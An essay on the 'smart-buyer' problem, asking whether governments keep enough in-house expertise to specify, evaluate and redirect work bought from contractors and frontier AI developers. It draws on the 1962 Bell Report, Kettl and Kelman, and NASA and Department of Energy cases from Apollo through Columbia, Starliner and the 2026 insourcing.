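# The smart-buyer problem: whether governments know enough to direct frontier AI developers

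## Why a government must understand what it buys

The smart-buyer problem is a term from the study of public administration for a government that pays outsiders for technical work but no longer has enough experts of its own to say what it wants, judge what it gets and change the work when it goes wrong. Such a government keeps the legal right to decide but may not be the one deciding in practice. When a state pays for or orders work at a frontier AI developer, the question now is whether officials direct that work or merely approve what the developer proposes.

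A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a state orders a developer to evaluate a model before release, and the developer's own staff choose the tests, run them and explain the results. An official who cannot tell a rigorous test from an easy one must rely almost entirely on the developer's explanation.

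The worry is much older than AI. American officials and scholars developed it while governments were buying missiles, telephone systems and office buildings.

### From the Bell Report to the smart owner

The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, made an early statement of the argument in its *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. President Kennedy had asked for a review of how the government contracted for scientific work. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and institutions outside the government did over 80 percent of the work.

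Bell and his co-signatories, among them the secretary of defense and the head of NASA, did not want to reverse the government's heavy reliance on contracts, which they thought served the national interest. But they insisted that full-time officials, answerable to the president and Congress, decide what work to undertake, when, by whom and at what cost, and be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results. To do this, they wrote, the government needed enough technical competence of its own that outside advice "does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". They believed that the government, particularly the US defense department, had in recent years come close to letting contractors' employees exercise functions that belonged to top officials, but that agencies were already correcting this.

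They also described how a government loses its competence. A series of decisions to contract out, each sensible on its own, could erode its ability to manage. Contractors offered scientists better salaries and facilities, and often received the more interesting assignments, which left government laboratories with routine work. The laboratories then had to help evaluate a growing number of contractors without extra staff, so their scientists had less time for the research that had attracted them. Many officials in charge of large programmes earned substantially less than the people who ran parts of those programmes for a contractor.

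The passages on decline are best read as informed testimony rather than measurement. Bell's group drew on questionnaires from 10 federal agencies and 71 installations, universities and contractors, and on interviews at 28 establishments. Some signatories ran agencies that stood to gain from the higher federal salaries they wanted Congress to grant.

Thirty years later, the public-administration scholar Donald Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that the government rarely buys in truly competitive markets, and that problems of governance and management grow as the market's imperfections grow. He was answering reformers of the left and right who had urged the government to hand work to private companies so that competition would make it efficient. His cases include a federal telecommunications system, the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and the production of nuclear weapons.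 Where competition is weak, the government has to supply the discipline that the market does not, so it must know what it wants and be able to judge what it has bought. Kettl wanted political leaders to change the mission and culture of existing agencies rather than enlarge the government.

The third text, the National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000), concerns buildings. By 2000 federal agencies were hiring companies to manage their construction projects as well as build them, while the number of federal architects and engineers fell, according to Government Executive's *Agencies turn to contractors to acquire new buildings* (2001). The council, the research arm of the US national academies, allowed this practice within limits. It borrowed the term "smart owner" from the construction industry to describe an owner with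 the skills to plan, guide and evaluate a project, usually in the form of a staff with professional qualifications and authority. It assigned the smart owner four functions and specified how much of each an outsider could do.

| Function of the smart owner | What an outsider may do | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Define the project | Manage planning and design | Leading the planning before the project starts; setting goals and priorities |
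| Set measures of progress | Collect data and measure | Choosing the measures |
| Monitor progress | Carry out the monitoring | The overall assessment, and decisions about risk |
| Provide commitment and stability | Manage particular projects | Leadership, the power to commit money, and responsibility for the result |

The council's account is the most practical of the three because it separates collecting information from deciding what it means. It also concerns buildings, the easiest case, because engineers have long known how to tell a sound building from an unsound one, and an owner who lacks that knowledge can hire someone who has it. A buyer of research cannot count on such knowledge existing, or on being able to hire someone who has it.

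### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these texts support an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. The supplier knows more about the work than the buyer does. It employs the people who do the work, and what they learn stays with the company.
2. Competition does not correct this. A rival can expose a bad offer only if there are rivals, and early contracts tend to thin them out. The Bureau of the Budget observed that companies sought research contracts for the know-how, which then put them in a preferred position for the production contracts that followed.
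3. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything in advance. In 1962 the usual research contract with industry paid the supplier's costs plus a fixed fee, because the parties could not say precisely what the work would achieve or what it would cost. Much of the deciding therefore happened after they had signed.
4. Hired advice needs judging too. A government can pay a second company to check the first, but it must then know whether the second is competent and honest. Bell's group worried about firms that advised on a weapons system and later sought the contract to build it. They noted that non-profit advisers have an interest as well, in the survival of their own institutions.
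5. So the buyer needs experts of its own.

The second premise does not hold for everything a government buys. In his 2001 working paper *Remaking Federal Procurement*, Steven Kelman describes how the US military dropped its official specification for chocolate chip cookie mix in 1996 and let mess sergeants order from commercial distributors' catalogues. The Pentagon does not need baking expertise for this, because a sergeant who dislikes the cookies can order others. The argument applies to purchases where the buyer has few suppliers to choose from and cannot easily judge the quality of the product.

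US purchasing rules reflect part of this conclusion. Part 7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal contracts, forbids agencies to hire contractors for "inherently governmental functions", meaning tasks that only government employees may perform. These include deciding what to buy, ordering changes in the work, and accepting or rejecting what the contractor delivers. A second list names services that agencies may generally buy, including help with drafting the statement of work, technical evaluation of other companies' proposals, and evaluation of another contractor's performance. It includes a warning that such services can come close to the forbidden kind. An agency could therefore comply while having one company write the requirement, a second assess the bids and a third inspect the result, as long as an official made each decision.

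Before an agency hires outsiders to evaluate proposals, the regulation requires the agency's head or a delegate to determine that not enough trained staff are readily available, either within the agency or from another federal agency. Outside evaluation is therefore formally an exception, but an agency that has lost its own experts can still hire outsiders if other agencies have none to spare.

The National Research Council recognized the gap and proposed a two-step test. An agency first asks whether a task involves deciding important issues, and keeps the task if it does. If the task consists of gathering information or carrying out decisions, the agency asks whether having an outsider do it would unduly compromise officials' power to decide, and keeps it if so. The second step is more valuable but also harder, because it takes some expertise to notice that an adviser has begun to make the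 decisions.

### Specify, evaluate, redirect

A smart buyer has three tasks, and each can fail separately.

The Bureau of the Budget described how agencies in the missile and aircraft programmes of its day often invited proposals before they had worked out usable specifications for what they wanted. Bidders answered with elaborate and expensive studies of systems that nobody had properly defined, and Bell's group complained of "brochuremanship". The practice used up scarce engineers on both sides, and the government usually ended up paying for the bidders' studies.

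Evaluating means judging what the supplier delivers. *Contracting Fairness*, Kettl's (2016) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, gives the example of background checks on federal employees. The government's personnel office hired companies to do the checks, including U.S. Investigative Services, and part of that company's pay depended on the number of clearances it approved. Investigators later found that some of its employees had falsified records and that the company had long certified checks as complete when they were not. The government could easily count the certificates, but it could not tell from the count whether anyone had done the checking, which was what mattered.

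Bell's group observed that officials who lack technical criteria tend to check whether the contractor followed administrative and financial procedures, not whether the work is any good. A contractor's files may therefore be in order even when its work is poor.

Redirecting work that is under way requires knowing what can still change and what the change should cost. In 1962, contractors often used changes to a system's characteristics to justify cost overruns. A buyer who asks for a new feature halfway through and cannot estimate its price has to accept the supplier's figure, which may include the cost of the supplier's earlier mistakes. A buyer can also fail by not intervening. The National Research Council warned that an owner who routinely lets costs exceed the agreed limit can ruin a project.

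### How much checking deters a supplier

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers helps show whether a buyer must understand the work or could instead rely on harsh enough penalties for bad suppliers.

A supplier can gain an amount s by cutting a corner. The buyer catches it with probability d, and the supplier then loses p in fines, repayments or lost orders. On average, cutting the corner brings the supplier s − d × p. If the supplier cares only about this average, the threat deters it only when

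d × p > s.

If the gain from haste is s = 10 and the penalty is p = 50, the detection rate d must exceed 0.2, so the buyer has to catch more than one cut corner in five. A less competent buyer who catches one in ten would need a penalty above 100 for the same effect. If the buyer pays a fee for each finished item, and this doubles the gain from haste to 20, the buyer has to catch more than two in five at the original penalty of 50.

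The arithmetic also illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose the buyer hires a testing firm that finds the cut corner 40 percent of the time, twice the threshold in the first example. If officials understand the firm's findings well enough to act on them in only 40 percent of those cases, then d = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the supplier cuts the corner, even though the firm's detection rate would have been high enough to prevent this if officials could have acted on every finding.

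Penalties can replace some of the buyer's knowledge. The Bureau of the Budget favoured penalty clauses for inadequate performance where the task permits them. But a government with only one possible supplier will hesitate to ruin it, and a supplier that knows this will expect a smaller penalty than the contract specifies.

The calculation leaves out honest error and ordering the wrong thing. A supplier that does not know it has made a mistake is not weighing s against p, and no fine will make it find the mistake. When the government orders the wrong thing, the supplier delivers exactly what the contract requires, so there is no violation to catch, but the government still does not have what it needs. Penalties help with only the second of the buyer's three tasks, evaluation, and only against a supplier that knows it is cheating. The other two, specifying and redirecting, still depend on what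 the buyer knows.

### Kelman's objection

Kelman headed the US Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997 and led the reforms that loosened federal purchasing rules. He agreed with Kettl that the government must buy well, and thought agencies should treat buying as one of their central skills, since NASA, for example, spent 78 percent of its budget on contracts. But he disagreed with Kettl about what the skill consists of. He argued that a government that buys computers or job training "need not know how to produce" them. It needs to work out a business strategy (what to ask for, under what kind of contract and with what incentives), choose the right supplier, and administer the contract after signing. Kelman saw most of this work as ordinary management.

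Technical experts often make reluctant contract managers. Kettl describes how scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency saw contract work as a stigma and escaped it as fast as they could, and some of it fell to poor performers. Hiring more scientists would not have solved that problem.

Kelman also doubted that the government loses control when it contracts out work. Almost all the officials he interviewed said contractors were easier to direct than civil servants. One described a security breach involving a contractor's employee, who lost his job within an hour, and a federal employee, whose case had so far taken three meetings and 30 hours of staff time. Many contracts that reimburse costs also let officials give technical direction as the work proceeds, so the government need not be powerless even if, as the third premise holds, no contract covers everything.

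Kelman noted, however, that these levers work better where the government can replace a bad contractor. That is a large concession, because Kettl's argument concerns purchases where replacement is hard. We can learn little about those purchases from what Kelman's officials said about ordinary service contracts. The right to give technical direction also helps only when officials are able to give good direction.

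Kelman also challenged the evidence that critics of contracting cite, such as cost overruns. He pointed to research in which 47 large civilian projects, such as refineries and nuclear plants, had more cost growth on average than the Pentagon's major weapons of the 1960s. Suppliers did not seem to be unusually profitable either. Aerospace and defense firms earned an average return on equity of 14 percent in 1994–98, compared with 17 percent for makers of car parts. An overrun alone therefore does not prove that a contractor outwitted an ignorant agency, because some work is hard to price. The profit figures are less conclusive, because a supplier can waste money without keeping any of it, and a government can pay a fair price for something it should not have ordered.

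Kelman was closer to Kettl on technical knowledge than his opening suggests. He said the government often needs people who understand the subject of the contract when it sets requirements, evaluates proposals and cost estimates, gives technical direction, or checks compliance with specialised rules. He rejected the further claim that an agency must do some of the production itself to keep such people, which would mean that only an agency with programmers can supervise programmers.

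The National Research Council suggested that agencies that provide buildings to the rest of government keep a portion of planning, design or construction management in house, because junior staff need hands-on experience. It added that in-house work does not guarantee competence. Bell gave a different reason for keeping work in house at a congressional hearing in July 1962, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*. He said an agency finds out which skills it must keep only during development, so in-house and contracted work should overlap.

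The council also cited a finding by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that organisations with better-than-average systems for acquiring facilities all kept some central engineering staff. This supports keeping experts, which Kelman did not dispute, more than it supports keeping production in-house. The finding is also only a correlation, and good management may explain both why these organisations kept engineers and why they acquired facilities well.

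### Knowledge, contracting skill and authority

The dispute between Kettl and Kelman is easier to judge if we separate three things a buyer may lack. Technical knowledge is understanding what is being bought. Contracting skill is knowing how to choose suppliers, write contracts and administer them. Authority is the power to make a decision stick. A remedy for one does little for the others, and it is not always clear which one a source is about. In his 2016 testimony, Kettl argued that a smart buyer needs smart employees, but he wanted the government to start by closing the shortage in its acquisition workforce, the staff who handle purchasing, which is closer to Kelman's prescription than to Bell's.

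The balance depends on how a state deals with a supplier. A government that buys a product needs all three. A government that orders a company to do something, such as test a product before selling it, needs less contracting skill, but it needs the legal power to give the order and enough technical knowledge to judge the company's response.

Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, because discussions of expertise tend to assume that someone will listen to the experts. In 1962, the Bureau of the Budget found that contractors' scientists could often bypass the official hierarchy and advise on programmes at the highest levels of government, which the government's own scientists frequently could not do. Agencies had relied mainly on outside advisers, and Bell's group recommended that they involve government laboratories more often in technical advice and broad programme decisions.

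## NASA from Apollo to commercial crew flights

When the Bell Report appeared in 1962, NASA was early in its programme to land people on the Moon. Over the next six decades, the agency went from building rocket stages in its own shops to buying seats on spacecraft that companies own. Its history therefore allows a comparison of the same buyer with a great deal of in-house expertise and with less, although its budgets and technology also changed.

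### Who worked on Apollo

Industry did most of the work on Apollo. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. NASA had fewer than four contractor employees for each civil servant in 1960 and about eleven in 1965.

But NASA was hiring engineers too. The figures below are from NASA's *Historical Data Book* and are for the middle of each year. They leave out temporary staff, who numbered about 2,200 in mid-1966.

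| Year | Permanent employees | Scientific and technological staff among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,358 | 10,695 | 38% |
| 1964 | 31,285 | 12,249 | 39% |
| 1965 | 32,697 | 13,115 | 40% |
| 1966 | 33,538 | 13,556 | 40% |
| 1967 | 33,677 | 13,956 | 41% |
| 1968 | 32,342 | 13,851 | 43% |

NASA had only 5,164 scientific and technological staff at the end of 1960. That group was still growing slightly in 1967, although NASA's permanent staff as a whole had begun to shrink.

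Many of NASA's early employees came from organisations that built and tested things themselves. At the end of 1960, 49 percent worked in laboratories that had belonged to NACA, the government's aeronautics research body until 1958. Another 33 percent worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center under Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the V-2 rocket in Germany and then missiles for the US Army.

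Von Braun called his team's way of working the "dirty hands" philosophy. According to American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*, he told Marshall's technical divisions to keep doing some projects in house, chosen to keep their knowledge current. He thought this was the best preparation for judging what contractors proposed and delivered. Marshall's shops built the lower stage of the first Saturn rocket. In the spring of 1963, the office that managed the Saturn programme had only 154 employees, but it could call on nine technical divisions with several hundred people each.

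Von Braun, who ran the centre, had the same habit. In 1967 he noticed the inlet pressure that engineers had simulated in an engine test, and asked in the margin of the weekly note whether the Saturn V's second stage could now run its hydrogen tank at a lower pressure. He also asked what the people responsible for the stage were doing about it.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center kept a resident office in each major contractor's plant, with technical and contract staff who could make some decisions on the spot. NASA's managers called the wider practice of close oversight "contractor penetration". Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, said that how closely Marshall watched a contractor depended on how new the technology was and how much the center knew about it.

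This gave NASA a say in how companies organised themselves. At Douglas Aircraft, which built the Saturn V's third stage, Marshall's managers thought that no single part of the company properly controlled the testing. "We forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity," Lee James, a Marshall manager, told a programme review in 1964, referring to the company's test site. After a weld failed that July and destroyed a test stage, Marshall also made Douglas change its welding method in certain areas. James did not intend to supervise the company this closely for ever. He wanted to concentrate on getting the first stage delivered, and trusted Douglas to build the rest.

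Contractors disliked this close supervision at first. Most had worked for the Air Force, which tended to leave them alone once they had signed a contract. One executive complained that some of Marshall's managers watched their contractor counterparts one to one. Rees said that the companies came to see the benefit, but he was not a neutral source because he was one of the people supervising them.

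### The second stage of the Saturn V

North American Aviation built the Saturn V's second stage, the S-II, at Seal Beach in California. The stage was 10 metres across, with very thin walls and almost a kilometre of welds, many of them accurate to a third of a millimetre. NASA made the job harder by cutting weight from the S-II to compensate for the Apollo spacecraft growing heavier. Carrying one more kilogram of payload meant removing 14 kilograms from the first stage, four or five from the second, or one from the third, but the third stage was already in production, so the S-II was the best place left to cut.

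In June 1964, Marshall's staff found one of the earliest serious faults, according to Roger Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), NASA's history of the rocket. The insulation on the hydrogen tank had not passed all its tests. Under simulated flight conditions, its nylon outer layer came away from the honeycomb beneath it. The company's managers had not known about the problem and were shocked. Tests that October showed that the welds were weaker than expected.

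On 29 September 1965 an S-II test stage broke apart at 144 percent of its limit load, the greatest load engineers expect it to bear in use. Marshall sent one team to look for the cause and another to go through the debris. General Edmund O'Connor, who ran Marshall's dealings with industry, told von Braun that the S-II programme was "out of control".

NASA headquarters then sent a larger team under General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, who chose people with experience of this contractor. The team spent two weeks there, with sub-teams for planning, contracts, engineering, manufacturing and quality. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), they told the company that its estimate for ten stages had more than tripled, that important deliveries were more than a year late, and that NASA's inspectors were catching many defects that the company's own inspectors had missed. Officials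 relying only on the company's inspection records would not have known about those defects.

Phillips offered his ideas on staffing only as suggestions, and wrote that solving North American's internal problems was the company's responsibility. But he had some influence over its income, and he recommended that NASA delay putting the S-II on an incentive contract, which ties part of the company's fee to its performance, until the programme was under control. He also asked for a plan by the end of January and said that the same team should return in March.

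Rees went further in a private memorandum with only three copies. He wrote that if the company did not improve in 1966, NASA should seriously consider whether to order more stages from it. The government owned most of the factory and could in principle turn it over to another contractor. Rees admitted that this would cause serious disruption, and complained that the contractor had the government "tightly over a barrel". George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, told North American's president that he regretted not having pressed harder, more than a year earlier, for far-reaching steps such as moving the project to another division.

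NASA therefore understood the problem well but could not easily replace the supplier, which is consistent with the argument's second premise, about weak competition, so it tried to improve the supplier. Marshall paid for overtime and extra staff. North American put Robert Greer, a retired Air Force general, in charge of the S-II in January 1966, and replaced the president of the whole division in 1967, after a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts. Progress was slow. In May 1966 a North American crew in Mississippi burst the hydrogen tank of a test stage and destroyed the stage, unaware that its pressure sensors and relief switches were disconnected.

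Marshall's technical help is easiest to trace in the welding. Late in 1966 Werner Kuers of Marshall and Ralph Ruud of North American formed a joint committee on the weld between the dome and the wall of the hydrogen tank, where the edges had to line up to within 0.69 millimetres. They cut the humidity in the plant from between 50 and 60 percent to 30 percent and curtained off a clean area. North American had been moving the welding tool around the stage, but the committee switched to keeping the tool still and turning the stage, which Marshall had found worked better in its own experiments and on the Saturn V's first stage. North American produced its first error-free weld of this kind in January 1968, when it had only half a dozen stages left to build.

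Bilstein attributes the recovery mainly to the reorganisation of North American's management, which NASA had pushed for, and calls NASA's influence extremely significant. But Greer thought that Marshall's engineers and their red tape sometimes slowed the effort to catch up.

The Saturn V's first stage caused far fewer problems. Marshall had built the earliest examples in its own shops and trained Boeing's employees on them before Boeing took over. But that stage burned a form of kerosene instead of liquid hydrogen, which made its tanks easier to build, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from Marshall's involvement.

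NASA's administrator, James Webb, thought Marshall could go too far in checking contractors' work. In a story told in American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, Marshall's engineers took apart every second stage that North American delivered, until Webb told von Braun to stop because "We've got to trust American industry." One of the engineers then showed Webb a rag and said it was the kind of thing they found inside. The two sides agreed that NASA would spend 10 percent of its funding on keeping expertise in house and checking contractors.

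The story seems to come from a 1987 interview and may have been embellished over time. In Bilstein's account, the stages went to Mississippi for testing, not to Huntsville to be taken apart. If the rule worked as described, though, NASA was budgeting for its own knowledge as a regular cost of contracting, as the Bell Report had recommended.

### The shuttle gets a single operator

NASA's budget began to fall in fiscal year 1966, before anyone had walked on the Moon, according to Sylvia Fries's *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (1992). The Marshall Space Flight Center's permanent staff fell from 7,517 at the end of 1964 to 6,400 by mid-1968.

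By the 1990s NASA was trying to cut the cost of running the space shuttle, which had first flown in 1981. In 1995 a team under Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's centre in Houston, described the shuttle as a mature and reliable system and recommended that NASA put one company in charge of operating it. NASA's own safety advisory panel objected that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency". In 1996 NASA gave the work without a competition to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and North American Aviation's successor, Rockwell.

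The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, set up after the loss of a shuttle in 2003, published the size of the programme's workforce in the years around this contract.

| Year | NASA civil servants | Contractor employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 26,310 |
| 1996 | 2,596 | 21,029 |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 16,291 |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 15,744 |

Civil-service staff fell by 55 percent and contractor staff by 40 percent. More than half of the civil-service reduction had happened by 1996, so the contract cannot have caused all of it.

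The job of the remaining civil servants also changed, from what NASA called "oversight" to what it called "insight". Government inspectors and engineers had previously checked work on the shuttle themselves at set points and signed for it. Now they checked less of the work directly and relied more on the contractor's own data and reports. NASA cut the number of mandatory government inspection points by more than half.

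### What the Columbia board blamed

The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had made a hole in the front edge of the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it on the return.

In its 2003 report, the board wrote that contracting and staff cuts had stripped NASA of the "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that had once allowed it to oversee safety. The board considered the shuttle still experimental, and disagreed with the idea behind the 1996 contract that it was a routine vehicle which a company could operate with light supervision.

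But the board did not conclude that outsourcing had caused the accident. It listed organisational causes including years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA's managers were working towards a launch in February 2004 that would complete the core of the International Space Station. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it hard for them to challenge the programme. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

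The events of the flight support the board's emphasis. Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after the launch, and a team from NASA and its contractors tried to estimate the damage. The team relied on Boeing engineers, who used a computer model called Crater. Its makers had tested it on debris hundreds of times smaller than this piece. Boeing was moving the work from California to Texas, and the engineer who ran the model in Houston had little experience with it. Expertise was short at the supplier as well as at NASA.

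Engineers at NASA and United Space Alliance were worried about the wing and wanted pictures of it from military satellites or telescopes. They made three separate requests through different routes, and managers acted on none of them. The engineers knew enough to see that the pictures were needed but lacked the authority to obtain them. The board's main organisational recommendation was to give authority over the shuttle's technical requirements, and any exceptions to them, to an independent technical body with its own funding.

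A better-staffed NASA might still have done better. Engineers with years of work on the wing could have challenged the computer model more confidently, and managers with the same background might have understood why the requests mattered. But employing experts does not ensure that leaders hear what they find. Phillips made his findings in 1965, when Marshall's laboratories were close to their largest, yet Webb apparently learned of them only after the Apollo fire.

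### Two spacecraft from the same buyer

After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. In September 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts for two American replacements, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing's Starliner and $2.6 billion for SpaceX's Crew Dragon. The companies would own and operate the spacecraft. NASA set the requirements, reviewed the companies' evidence that the spacecraft met them, and decided whether to certify each one to carry its astronauts. It gave the companies much more freedom over design than it had given North American on Apollo, and they were supposed to pay for any cost overruns.

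SpaceX first carried astronauts to the space station in May 2020 and has taken crews there regularly since. Boeing's Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and failed to reach the station because it had set its clock incorrectly. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, several thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft after about nine months in orbit.

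NASA's expertise seems unlikely to explain a difference this large, since both companies dealt with the same NASA office under the same type of contract. Boeing had the larger contract and decades of experience in human spaceflight, so a buyer judging by reputation would probably have expected SpaceX, not Boeing, to fail.

However, NASA did not give SpaceX and Boeing equal attention. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, told reporters in July 2020 that it had been natural to spend more time on SpaceX, whose approach was newer, and that NASA had perhaps not taken the time it needed with Boeing's more traditional approach. Closer checking may therefore have contributed to SpaceX's success. After the first Starliner flight, NASA partly returned to its methods of the 1960s. Its remedy, described in NASA's *Update on Orbital Flight Test Independent Review Team*, was to place its own staff with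 Boeing's software team, carry out more software audits and reassess how Boeing had verified its software safeguards.

The thrusters still failed on Starliner's crewed test flight. In February 2026 NASA published the findings of its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The investigators found hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* reports that they also found critical weaknesses in "NASA's oversight model". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that they blamed the agency's own leadership and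 culture. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, took a share of the responsibility, saying in NASA's announcement of the findings that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it.

The investigators made 61 recommendations, according to Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026) of Bloomberg, and NASA said it would not fly another crew on Starliner until the technical problems were solved. NASA's investigation therefore supports the limited claim that weak supervision let through mistakes that Boeing had made.

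Boeing's fixed-price contract did not prevent Starliner's problems. By early 2025 the company had written off about $2 billion on the spacecraft, roughly half the value of the contract. The threat of such a loss may stop a company from knowingly cutting corners, but not from making honest mistakes, so a buyer with a fixed-price contract still has to do some of the checking itself.

NASA's inspector general found problems with both the agency's safety reviews and its price negotiations. In 2016 the office reported that NASA was taking too long to review the companies' hazard reports, which describe possible dangers and how the design controls them, and that late responses could lead to costly redesign. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) estimated that a seat would cost $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX. It also found that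 NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to avoid a gap in flights and to keep Boeing in the programme.

The inspector general considered $187 million of this unnecessary and noted that NASA had not given SpaceX the chance to propose a solution. NASA disputed part of the finding. The failure was more one of contracting skill than of engineering. The episode also suggests that NASA worried about losing one of its two suppliers, even under a contract meant to hold the company to its price.

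In the summer of 2024, NASA benefited from having a second supplier. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the astronauts home safely. Engineers from NASA and Boeing tested a thruster on the ground and studied the data from orbit, but NASA's managers thought too much remained uncertain and decided in August to send the capsule home without them. It landed safely, though that does not show the risk was acceptable. NASA needed engineers who could judge the thrusters and a SpaceX capsule that could bring the astronauts home instead. Rees could also judge North American's work, but he had no alternative second stage for the Saturn V.

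### Bringing work back in house

NASA's next change of policy came after about 4,000 of its 17,500 employees accepted the Trump administration's offers of paid resignation or early retirement in 2025. Isaacman, who became administrator that December, ordered NASA's centres in February 2026 to identify engineering, operations and other core work that contractors were doing and to propose what civil servants should take over. His directive is published in SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026).

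Isaacman argued that NASA had come to depend on contractors partly because of artificial limits on hiring civil servants. He thought this dependence had eroded NASA's knowledge, raised the risk of its programmes and added well over a billion dollars a year in overhead. His directive also called for contracts to give NASA access to the drawings, software, tools and parts it needs to repair equipment itself. Without that access, engineers who know a machine well may still have to ask the supplier to change it. A contractor could reasonably reply that Isaacman has yet to show that the same work will cost less inside NASA.

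Isaacman said that contractors made up 75 percent of NASA's workforce, as SAN reported in *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*. That is three contractor employees for each civil servant, compared with eleven in 1965. The two counts probably do not cover the same people, since the 1965 count included workers at factories and universities across the country. The ratio is also a poor guide to whether NASA is a smart buyer. In 1965 contractors supplied most of the labour, but NASA had laboratories that could check a company's weld and show the company how to do it better.

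The policy is clearer than the number of jobs NASA will move. In March 2026, Isaacman spoke of bringing "thousands of people back into the organization" (SpacePolicyOnline, *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA*, 2026). In April, SAN reported that NASA had not yet settled the exact number. Some contractor staff have become civil servants, including the test expert Ray Williams (SatNews, *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant*, 2026).

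The Ritz Herald's *Margarita Howard on What NASA's Insourcing Leaves Behind* (2026) reports that NASA has already converted the contractors who staffed mission control in Houston to civil servants, but the article is a flattering profile of a contractor's chief executive and gives no count. National Law Review's *NASA Insourcing* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general is auditing the transfers. It also cites congressional auditors' finding that NASA spent more than $18 billion on contractor services in fiscal year 2024. Only part of that work is a candidate for moving in house.

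Some of the new staff are specialists recruited from industry for terms of about two years, through a programme called NASA Force. NASA also borrowed people during Apollo. In the autumn of 1964 the Air Force lent it 42 officers with useful experience of managing large missile programmes. But the dozen or so who went to Marshall joined a centre where many of the engineers had worked together for decades. Specialists on short terms cannot replace that kind of experience if they have few permanent colleagues to pass their knowledge on to.

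Howard, the chief executive in the Ritz Herald profile, says that an engineer who leaves a contractor for the civil service brings personal skills, but the contractor keeps the records of costs, past problems and how the programme ran. She has a business reason to stress this, but a buyer does need those records to judge what the next change should cost.

Eisner's *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (2026) reports that some of NASA's permanent engineers told the broadcaster NPR that the agency's abrupt relocations over the previous several months had left them without equipment and staff they needed to build sophisticated spacecraft. These accounts come from people who had to move and may not be typical of NASA as a whole. But von Braun's engineers learned to judge contractors' work by doing similar work themselves, which required functioning laboratories as well as jobs.

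## The Department of Energy and the contractors who run its sites

The US Department of Energy has depended on contractors for longer than NASA, which built up its own engineering staff for Apollo and later lost part of it. Companies and universities have run the department's nuclear sites since the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Under a management-and-operating contract, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a contractor employs the workforce and runs the site day to day.

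The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 22 of these contracts in *Department of Energy* (2016). They cost almost $19 billion in fiscal year 2015. The department repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, part of which usually depends on how officials rate the contractor's performance. GAO reports that a good rating also earns the company extra years on some contracts, and that the contractor can draw the money before anyone reviews an invoice.

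GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) found that officials generally gave these contractors high ratings and paid out more than 90 percent of the available incentives. The contractors may have deserved the money, but officials who could not tell excellent work from ordinary work might have paid just as much.

When a new contractor takes over a site, most of the workforce stays and only the senior managers leave. This keeps the site running safely, but it also means the people who know it best have usually never worked for the government.

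Contractors far outnumber federal employees at the department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up after decades of weapons production. The office had 856 federal employees at the end of September 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) reports that its contractors have more than 25,000 workers, or about 29 for each federal employee, and that 95 percent of the office's $8 billion annual budget goes to contracts.

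The ratio is higher still at Hanford in Washington State, the office's largest site by federal staff. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, reports that Hanford's federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal year 2025, a loss of 31 percent rather than the 37 percent in the headline. About 13,000 people work there, so each federal employee has about 60 others to oversee.

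Kettl chose nuclear weapons production as an extreme example of the government buying without a competitive market. The government is the only lawful customer for American warheads, and often only one plant made a given part. Companies could compete to run the plant, but officials could not compare its product with another plant's. They therefore had to judge the work themselves, although most of the people who understood it worked for the contractor.

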